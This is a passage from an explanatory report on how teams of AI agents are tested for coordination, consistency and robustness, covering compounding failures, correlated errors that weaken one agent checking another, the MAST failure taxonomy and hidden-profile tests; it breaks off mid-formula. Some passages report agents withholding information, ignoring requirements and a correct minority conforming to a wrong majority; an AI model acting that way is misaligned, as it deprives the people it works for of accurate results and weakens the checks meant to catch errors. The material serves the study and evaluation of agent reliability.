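# Testing whether teams of AI agents coordinate and stay reliable over time

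## Agent teams and what it means for them to be reliable over time

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans again. A team is two or more agents that affect one another's work. Companies and researchers use teams to write software, investigate questions and process documents, and some teams run for hours, weeks or months. The agents divide the work, message each other and edit the same files. Whether they do this well, and keep doing it well, is a separate question from how capable each agent is.

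*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the engineering definition of reliability to AI. Under this definition, a reliable system performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and there is evidence that it does. A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a system gets right, isn't tied to a period of time. A score of 90% on one-hour tasks doesn't show how well the same team will work in its third week.

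### How an agent carries its past forward

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model produces text. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, turning its text into actions and the results of those actions back into text. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, files and services.

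The model retains nothing of the job between turns, so on every turn the harness has to resend the instructions, earlier messages, tool calls and their results. All of this must fit into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. When the history of a long job no longer fits, a common remedy is a memory summary, a shortened record that the agent writes and then works from instead of the full history. If a user told the agent on the first day never to touch the billing records and the summary leaves this out, the instruction no longer has any effect unless it is also in a file that the agent happens to open again.

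Ten agents in a team may run on the same model with the same instructions, but each running instance has its own context, as Reid and colleagues point out. One agent learns what another has found only through a shared file or a handoff, in which an agent passes a task, result or message to another. The handoff is usually much shorter than the history behind it. To find where a fact got lost, a tester needs the trace, which is the full log of a run with its messages, tool calls and results.

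Agent teams tend to follow one of three arrangements. In the most common, an orchestrator hands out tasks to worker agents and collects their results. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that had deliberately connected agents to one another. The exception was coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts workers to handle parts of a job in parallel. In the second arrangement, equal peers divide the work among themselves through messages or a shared workspace. The third is a pair, such as a writer and a reviewer.

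How the agents in a team are arranged determines where information gets lost. Pan and colleagues note that an orchestrator can become a single point of failure because everything passes through it, while closely connected peers can talk each other into a false consensus. When agents work in a chain, each summarising for the next, some of the evidence is lost at each step.

### Coordination, consistency and robustness

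Coordination means dividing work, sharing information and combining the results so that the team reaches its goal. Consistency means producing results of the same quality each time the team repeats a task. Robustness means continuing to work when an agent, tool or message fails or is misleading.

Researchers have measured consistency and robustness numerically for single agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times and scored the agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five, because both are predictable. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36. They measured robustness as accuracy under some disturbance, such as tools that return errors, divided by accuracy under normal conditions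 and capped at 1.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Consistency stayed low for all of them, and overall reliability improved far less than accuracy did, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the settings allowed it. In the robustness tests, most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but, oddly, many had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently. This weakness is worrying for a team because agents constantly rephrase things for one another.

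Coordination has no such single-agent measure, so testing the members one by one is not enough. In an earlier report from the same Australian group, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance work. One component retrieves a procedure that has since been replaced, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though each did roughly what it was meant to do. A test of the language model alone would probably have supplied the right procedure and found no fault. Tests of single agents tend to use clean inputs, whereas most inputs in a team are the outputs of other agents.

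### Chains of steps and repeated runs

Much of the unreliability that seems mysterious comes from small chances of failure compounding over many steps. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right fails about 63% of such tasks.

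Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on nine mostly older models, each working alone, on tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. A curve of this shape fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The formula is still an idealisation because it leaves out recovery, and an agent that notices and repairs a mistake does better than pⁿ.

The same multiplication applies to repeated runs. If an agent with p = 0.8 on some task tries it five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, while the chance of five successes is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The first figure matters to a company that can pick the best of five attempts, and the second to one that sends every attempt to a customer.

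*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 507 business tasks such as refunds, changed bookings and insurance claims. Each model tried each task 20 times, and a program checked the resulting database for wrong, missing or extra changes. Qwen3.8-27B, a freely available model, succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt rate, 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times.

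If every task had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.0003). Instead it did so on almost half. The model nearly always solves some tasks and almost never solves others, so the average of 66.5% describes few of them. The formula therefore holds only for one task at a time, and using an average success rate in it underestimates how often a team will succeed in every run. The only sound way to measure that is to run the same task many times.

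### Long runs and degradation

The same calculation works for hours instead of steps. If a team has a 1% chance of failing in each hour, whether its first or its hundredth, it survives a day with probability 0.99²⁴ = 0.79 and a week with probability 0.99¹⁶⁸ = 0.18. Of twenty such teams, about four will fail on the first day and about sixteen by the end of the week. The total grows because the teams have had more hours in which to fail, but an observer may well conclude that they wore out, even though their hourly risk never changed.

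Degradation, by contrast, means that a team becomes more likely to fail the same task the longer it has been running, so its hourly failure rate must rise. The table compares a sound team, a team that is weak from the start, and a team that starts sound and deteriorates.

| Chance of failing in each hour | Survives one day | Survives three days | Survives one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
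| 5%, constant | 0.29 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| 1% on the first day, doubling every day | 0.79 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |

A single survival figure can't distinguish the three teams, because the sound and deteriorating teams look identical after one day, and the weak and deteriorating teams look identical after a week. The tester has to record when each failure happened and calculate, for each day, what share of the teams still running failed that day.

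Failure counts also mean little unless we know how long the systems ran. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars, whose makers had to report each time a car left autonomous mode on a public road in California. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. For agents, the rate could be measured per hour of work or per tool call. Pan and colleagues found no public field data that reports agents' failures by either measure.

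Even a proper failure rate can mislead. It may rise because the work got harder, which is why the definition requires the task to stay the same. It may also fall without any team improving, because the weaker teams tend to drop out first. If half the teams fail at 0.2% an hour and half at 3%, the average starts at 1.6%. After two days, most of the weak teams have dropped out, and the average among the survivors is about 0.8%. This decline could mask a real deterioration.

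An early mistake can also spoil the steps that follow it. In Mittal's longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an early error. The failure rate rose within one task, but the same agent might have done well on a fresh task given to it at that moment. Benchmarks of ageing have to distinguish errors that carry forward within a task from a decline in the agent itself.

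Drift is a broader term than degradation. It covers any change from a team's initial behaviour, whether or not its results get worse. For example, a team whose messages have shrunk to half their length after a week has drifted, but it has degraded only if it also fails more often.

### Why a second agent is often a weak check

The obvious remedy for all this multiplication is to have one agent check another. If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. With correlated errors the sum comes out differently. For two agents with the same error rate q and an error correlation of ρ (0 if one agent's errors have no bearing on the other's, 1 if they always err together), the chance that both are wrong is

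q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both agents are wrong is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. When the first agent is wrong, the second is therefore also wrong in 55% of cases. Without a checker, a chain of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. If each step succeeds whenever at least one of the two agents is right, adding an independent checker raises this to 0.90, but a checker with a correlation of 0.5 raises it only to 0.57.

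In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes by comparing hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both missed a question picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from blind guessing among three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for blind guessing. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. It is more telling that accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

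This measure takes the questions that both models got wrong and records how often they gave the same wrong answer. It differs from the correlation in the formula, and both matter for a team. If two agents give different wrong answers, their disagreement can signal a problem, whereas identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

Newer measurements also show that different models make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.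 For rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran the study closest to the worked example. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56 on average, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Controlling for question difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, hardly changed the correlations among the leading models.

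A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three judges, the formula gives 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine somewhat older models from seven families and got 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

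Judges, however, only vote and do not work together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its result to another and a program scored both. In a third of the tasks, the two agents were copies of one small model. One copy failed on 39.4% of these tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

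The handoff itself could explain part of this, since a bad result makes the next agent's job harder. But it cannot explain all of it, because the pattern also appeared in two other set-ups where the agents never saw each other's output. Giving the second agent a different model significantly weakened the link in all three set-ups, but the link remained strong. When the models differed, whether they came from different companies made no consistent difference.

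Correlated failures make a backup agent less useful, but they help slightly in a chain where both agents must succeed, because the failures fall on the same tasks and leave more of the others intact. In such a chain, two agents that each succeed on 90% of tasks complete 81% together if their errors are independent and 85.5% if their errors correlate at 0.5. Treating the agents as independent therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of a team with a backup. The overestimate is more dangerous because the backup was added for safety.

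Mixing different kinds of models can make a team's judgements more independent, but it can also mean including weaker models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small, freely available ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own did better, with 93.3%. A check that does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running the code or looking up the record, avoids this trade-off if the team has access to one.

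### Three kinds of isolation

Teams often lack that access, and they can lack other kinds of contact too. People use "isolation" loosely for any such lack of contact, though the effects differ by kind.

A team is isolated from people when nobody reads its messages, answers its questions or corrects its course. Its errors then remain until an agent catches them, and judging by the figures above, agents tend to overlook the same things. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite the International AI Safety Report of the same year for the point that humans have fewer opportunities to step in when agents fail.

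A team is isolated from outside facts when it receives no search results, test results or documents beyond those it started with. Pan and colleagues observe that a stage of work that adds no information only reprocesses what was already there, and may lose details in the handoff. Ten rounds of discussion can help isolated agents use their evidence better but cannot add to it.

An agent is isolated from the other agents when it cannot see their messages or their work. Without that information, two agents may fix the same bug or build parts that do not fit together. Yet this is the only kind of isolation that designers sometimes want. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list conformity among the main ways teams fail, because agents can reinforce each other's errors when they should judge independently. Pan and colleagues therefore advise keeping agents' judgements separate until there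 is good reason to combine them.

A team can lack contact with people, with outside facts, or between its own agents, in any combination. Two chatbots talking without tools have no contact with people or outside facts, but unlimited contact with each other. A coding team working overnight has no contact with people, but it gets facts from the compiler and the tests. A worker whose orchestrator never forwards the other workers' results is cut off from them, even if a person is reading every line. To explain why an isolated team failed, a tester has to restore one kind of contact at a time to find out which absence caused the failure.

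## How teams fail on short tasks, and when they beat a single agent

A team that fails within half an hour has hardly had time to deteriorate, so its failure shows a weakness that was there from the start. Testers need to measure that weakness before they blame any failure on long running times. Short tasks are also practical to repeat thousands of times, so researchers have been able to read and compare many traces from them.

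### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of failure types that many later researchers have adopted. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks (ready-made software for building agent teams). They started without any categories, labelled whatever went wrong, and continued until further traces produced no new types of failure.

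Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed every disagreement and revised the definitions, and they did this three times. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In the final rounds κ reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the exercise covered only 15 traces, and the annotators had just spent about ten hours settling their differences. On two frameworks that had played no part in shaping the definitions, κ was 0.79.

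OpenAI's o1 model labelled all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. With worked examples in its instructions, it matched the experts on 94% of labels, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Chance agreement is high (about 74%, calculated from the κ formula) because most types of failure are absent from most traces. The model found 77% of the failures the experts marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm. The shares below, which add up to 100% of the labelled failures, are therefore approximate.

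| Group | Types and their share of all failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps 15.7%; not recognising that the task is done 12.4%; disobeying the task's requirements 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying an assigned role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; wandering off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
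| Verification (24%) | Checking wrongly 9.1%; checking too little or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

ChatDev is a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. When a user asked for a version of the word game Wordle that picks a new word each day and has no fixed word list, the team delivered a program with a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues blame the framework's design, specifically how it handles requirements, because a more explicit request had not helped. In other ChatDev runs, the agent playing the product chief ended discussions before the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same model.

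In one reported example of misalignment, a supervisor needed a phone agent to log in to a service. The phone agent had information on the required username format but didn't share it, and the supervisor didn't ask for it. The login failed repeatedly, and the team failed the task.

Verification also failed in ChatDev, when it wrote a chess program. The reviewing agents checked that the code compiled, but none tested it against the rules of chess, and the program was unusable. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6%.

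The second group's name is a little misleading, because its largest type, acting against one's own reasoning, can happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input require a second agent, but together they make up less than 3% of failures. Because the collection contains only teams, it can't show how many of these failures came from working as a team.

A common type of failure is also not necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to a controller agent running on newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, needless repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, while incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For all three models tested, incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other label.

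MAST is also limited because the teams it came from shared an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Some of its failure types, such as restarting the shared conversation, don't arise when every agent keeps a private context. Other failures appear instead, such as a team never discovering what one of its members can do.

Some failures don't show in the final result. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) describes three agents preparing a software deployment. One passes on a requirement to use a particular verified software image, another names a different image, and the third writes a complete, valid file that leaves out the verified image. In 900 tasks with four small models, how the team was arranged explained 7 to 40% of the variation in how far a marked piece of information travelled. Information loss was worst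 where one agent had to merge several inputs, because it tended to drop a requirement that only one of them contained.

### Finding the agent at fault

A developer who knows that verification failed still has to find out which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for this problem with 184 failures from 127 teams. The task is to find the decisive error, the earliest step at which correcting a mistaken action would have made the run succeed. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the failures, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

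Language models did much worse, whether they read the trace all at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. At best, they named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. On the longer traces of a hand-built team, no method found the step more than 9% of the time.

Later work has improved on this only slightly. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three models reading step by step found the right agent in 41 to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27%. About 60% of the time they came within three steps of the right one, which is close enough to show a person where to start reading. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that closed commercial models did only modestly better on the long traces than much smaller open ones.

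Part of the difficulty comes from the definition, which assigns blame to the earliest decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. If a programmer makes a mistake and a reviewer misses it, correcting either step would have saved the run, but the programmer gets the blame. Across many failures, this rule shifts blame away from reviewers, even though a better reviewer might prevent more failures than a better programmer.

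A successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids relying on experts' judgement. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *BLADE* (2026) removes leftover data that would reveal where the error was inserted. But each of these failures has one clear cause, whereas in natural failures several agents often make mistakes. A model's explanation of a natural failure deserves particular caution, because in *MAESTRO* (2026) several models judging the same answers disagreed about why the team had failed.

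### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Cemri and colleagues report that the frameworks they tested failed on 41 to 86.7% of tasks. The frameworks ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, and were tested on different benchmarks. Teams using newer models have not had obviously lower failure rates, but they were given different tasks, so the figures can't show whether teams have improved. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of team with models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average failure rate for each kind was between 52 and 63%. In a further test on web research, teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 failed on 50 to 65% of questions. Comparing teams with a single agent on the same tasks is more useful than comparing failure rates across these studies.

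That was the main purpose of the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT. The original version, from December 2025, tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. A 2026 revision added two software benchmarks, which raised the total to 260. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were teams. In the first team, three agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator directed three workers. In the third, three peers debated. The fourth was a hybrid, with both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools and, by the researchers' account, the same computing budget.

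| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | about 56% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
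| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |

On financial analysis, the team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, a gain of 28 percentage points. On planning, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences on them mean little.

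The traces show why planning suffered. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. The orchestrator assigned one worker to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two workers only added messages.

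In a sequential task, each action changes the starting point for the next. A second agent has to wait for the first and then rely on a description of what it did, so dividing the work saves no time and adds handoffs. With a fixed budget, messages between agents also leave fewer turns for the task. Financial analysis is easier to divide because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and neither needs the other's result until the end.

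The budgets may not have been equal, although the paper describes them as matched. Its appendix allows a single agent at most 10 iterations, but allows three workers under an orchestrator up to 45 in total (three each in up to five rounds). The paper also reports that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Those multiples are identical to the ratios of turns, such as 44.3 for the hybrid team against 7.2 for the single agent, so they may describe turns instead. Either way, the teams seem to have had more chances to act, which makes their losses on planning more convincing and their gain on financial analysis less convincing.

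In the study, errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator, relative to a single agent. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the traces, and not the increase in wrong answers. Judging by average success rates, independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, while teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents. The orchestrator probably helped, because it could compare the workers' results before combining them. But the independent teams did not compare results at all, even by majority vote, so they are a weak baseline.

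### Equal compute, and input that is hard to read

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more tightly and also offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory,

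I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material behind them. An agent that has C could always write the same messages itself and decide exactly as the team would, so an ideal reader of C never makes more errors than an ideal reader of M.

The argument holds only if the single agent makes full use of C and M comes from C alone. Real models often fail to make full use of C when the text is long or messy. And if the workers in a finance team open documents that a single agent would never have reached, their messages can contain information that isn't in C. This may explain much of the gain on financial analysis.

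To test the argument, Tran and Kiela at Stanford used questions that require linking several facts. They compared single agents with five kinds of team, without tools, on four models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. With up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, single agents averaged 41.8% and the teams 33.3 to 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents averaged 42.6% and the teams 38.7 to 42.3%, so the best team nearly matched them. Most of the teams beat single agents at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. Debate was the most consistent team design. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored a few points above the standard single agent on the harder question set, though the difference was within the margin of error.

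The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare a single agent's answers, question by question, with those of a team whose agents passed their reasoning along a chain. Of 1,175 questions, both were right on 265 and both were wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. On 23 of the 124 questions that the team alone got wrong, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent on 9 of the 72 questions that it alone got wrong. The team explored more possibilities, which sometimes helped it find the right answer but more often led it away from the question.

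Tran and Kiela damaged the input to look for the exception that the theory allows. The single agent still did better when they masked 30% of the input or replaced 30% with random words, but the team did better at 70%. This result comes from one small model, Qwen3-30B, and few real documents consist mostly of random words. The single agent stayed ahead throughout when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which was the test closest to ordinary clutter. Deleting words didn't give the team a clear advantage either, so the exception doesn't cover all noisy input.

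### What a fair single-agent baseline requires

An equal limit on reasoning doesn't make a comparison fair if one side leaves much of it unused. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a limit of 1,000 tokens but produced only about 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent, compared with 480 to 570 as a team. Asking the single agent to list ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering often improved its score. Testers should therefore report how much reasoning each side used and write the single agent's instructions as carefully as the team's.

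The single agent also needs the same tools, the same documents and the strongest model in the team. If the team produces several answers and picks one, the single agent should get as many attempts and the same method of choosing between them. Otherwise the tester will credit teamwork with gains that come from repeated attempts. The tester should fix the team's design before looking at the results, since the best of four team designs will often beat one agent by luck alone.

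Anyone comparing a team with a single agent also has to decide whether to hold tokens or time equal. Three agents working in parallel may use three times as many tokens and finish in half the time. A company in a hurry might accept that, while one that pays by the token might not. Both comparisons are legitimate, but either company can make little use of the results without knowing which one was made.

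### Does a team stop helping at 45%?

Kim, Gu and colleagues derived a much-simplified rule from their data, according to which adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit falls to zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%. There is an obvious reason for some such decline: an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time leaves little for a team to add.

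The exact threshold is uncertain because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the crossing point could be much higher or lower. The decline itself is statistically significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and correcting for this raises p to 0.105. The researchers call the rule their most robust finding because a related term remains significant after the correction. However, that term only shows that scores are higher on tasks where single agents do well, not whether a team helps.

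The rule also has exceptions on both sides of 45%. On office tasks, a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and the debating peers still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time, but adding an orchestrator made the results worse. The single agent's success rate was also mostly below 45% on Tran and Kiela's harder questions, and teams brought no reliable gain. A low success rate leaves room for improvement, but a team can improve on it only if the task divides into independent parts.

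Even if the threshold stays at 45%, a better model can change the advice for a task by raising the single agent's score above it. The three newest models in the study, all from late 2025, were tested on web research. GPT-5.2 alone answered 45% of the questions and its best team 48%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. These gains fit the rule, although each team score is the best of four. The statistical model also predicted that the hybrid team would win in all three cases, and it never did. Since none of these single agents scored above 45%, the results can't show whether teams stop helping beyond that point. Testing this on 2026 models would require truly equal budgets and tasks that a single agent already solves 60 or 80% of the time.

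## Teams whose members cannot see what the others know

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent gives the single agent everything the team has. But in ordinary work, the team's information is often divided among its members. Some agents can talk freely but don't realise that they know different things, while others have no way to communicate.

### When the shared facts mislead

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile test in 1985 to study how groups of people pool what they know. Every member receives a shared set of facts that favours the wrong option. Each member also receives private facts, which favour a different option when the group combines them. No member knows which facts are private.

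In the example below, from *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), four agents choose a supplier of hospital scanners. Each favourable fact adds one point to a supplier's score, and each unfavourable fact subtracts one. The example leaves out the original task's third supplier and four irrelevant facts.

| Fact | Who has it | Hallum | Ostrava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallum passed every electrical safety inspection | All four | +1 | |
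| Hallum reached 90% of repair callouts within two hours | All four | +1 | |
| Ostrava once failed a leakage test on a batch of scanners | All four | | −1 |
| Ostrava's price is about 8% lower | Agent 1 | | +1 |
| Ostrava's engineers reach any ward within four hours | Agent 2 | | +1 |
| Hallum raised its invoices by 11% after the first year | Agent 3 | −1 | |
| Hallum took nine days to answer urgent callouts | Agent 4 | −1 | |
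| Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit | Agent 4 | | +1 |
| Total | | 0 | +2 |

On the shared facts alone, Hallum leads Ostrava by 2 to −1. Each agent's private facts narrow the gap but don't close it, so all four agents start out preferring Hallum. When all the facts are combined, Ostrava scores higher.

Discussion tends to bring out shared facts more than private ones even if nobody is biased, because four agents can mention a shared fact and only one can mention a private fact. Suppose each agent mentions each fact it has with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A shared fact then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and a private one with probability 0.3. At least four of the five private facts have to come up before the discussion favours Ostrava, and the chance of that is about 3%. Even if agents mention each fact with probability 0.7, the chance is only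 53%.

People often fail the test too. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), groups discuss far more of what everyone knows than of what only one member knows, and they find the right answer less often than groups in which every member has all the facts.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a version of this test for the company's own models. Groups of four agents discussed two options in hiring, investment or property buying, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. If the four agents had voted by tossing coins, the better option would have received at least three votes in 31% of episodes, so the other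 models ranged from slightly better than chance to much worse.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) examines why teams fail when each agent has only some of the facts. The researchers built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 models. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts once they were shared, so the earlier failures on these tasks came mostly from agents not mentioning what they knew.

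This silence may come partly from the test's instructions, which asked agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those in which GPT-4.1 agents with partial information usually chose wrongly. The scores therefore measure how well groups do when the facts known to every member are misleading, but they don't measure how often that happens at work.

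Newer models still have this problem. When Imel and colleagues ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the group's majority was right in 24.6% of discussions, compared with 89.7% for the same model given every fact. Agents stated a private fact in full only 1.7% of the time, although the automatic search for matching text would have missed paraphrases. A separate agent deciding from the full transcript was right 25.6% of the time. Reading the discussion made its decisions worse, since it was right 35.9% of the time without the transcript or any other notes.

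Changing the procedure helped far more than lengthening the discussion. Li and colleagues designed a protocol in which each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the evidence and remaining doubts before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80.0%, even though the agents were not told that their information differed.

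### When a correct minority gives way

An agent that has worked out the right answer may still keep quiet about it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled a group in which only a few agents are right. In each round, a correct agent states the majority's answer instead of its own with probability c. If it does, it then adopts that answer with probability a. Agents who speak up prompt others to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves agents towards the right answer. From one round to the next, the correct minority is multiplied by

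1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

It grows only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

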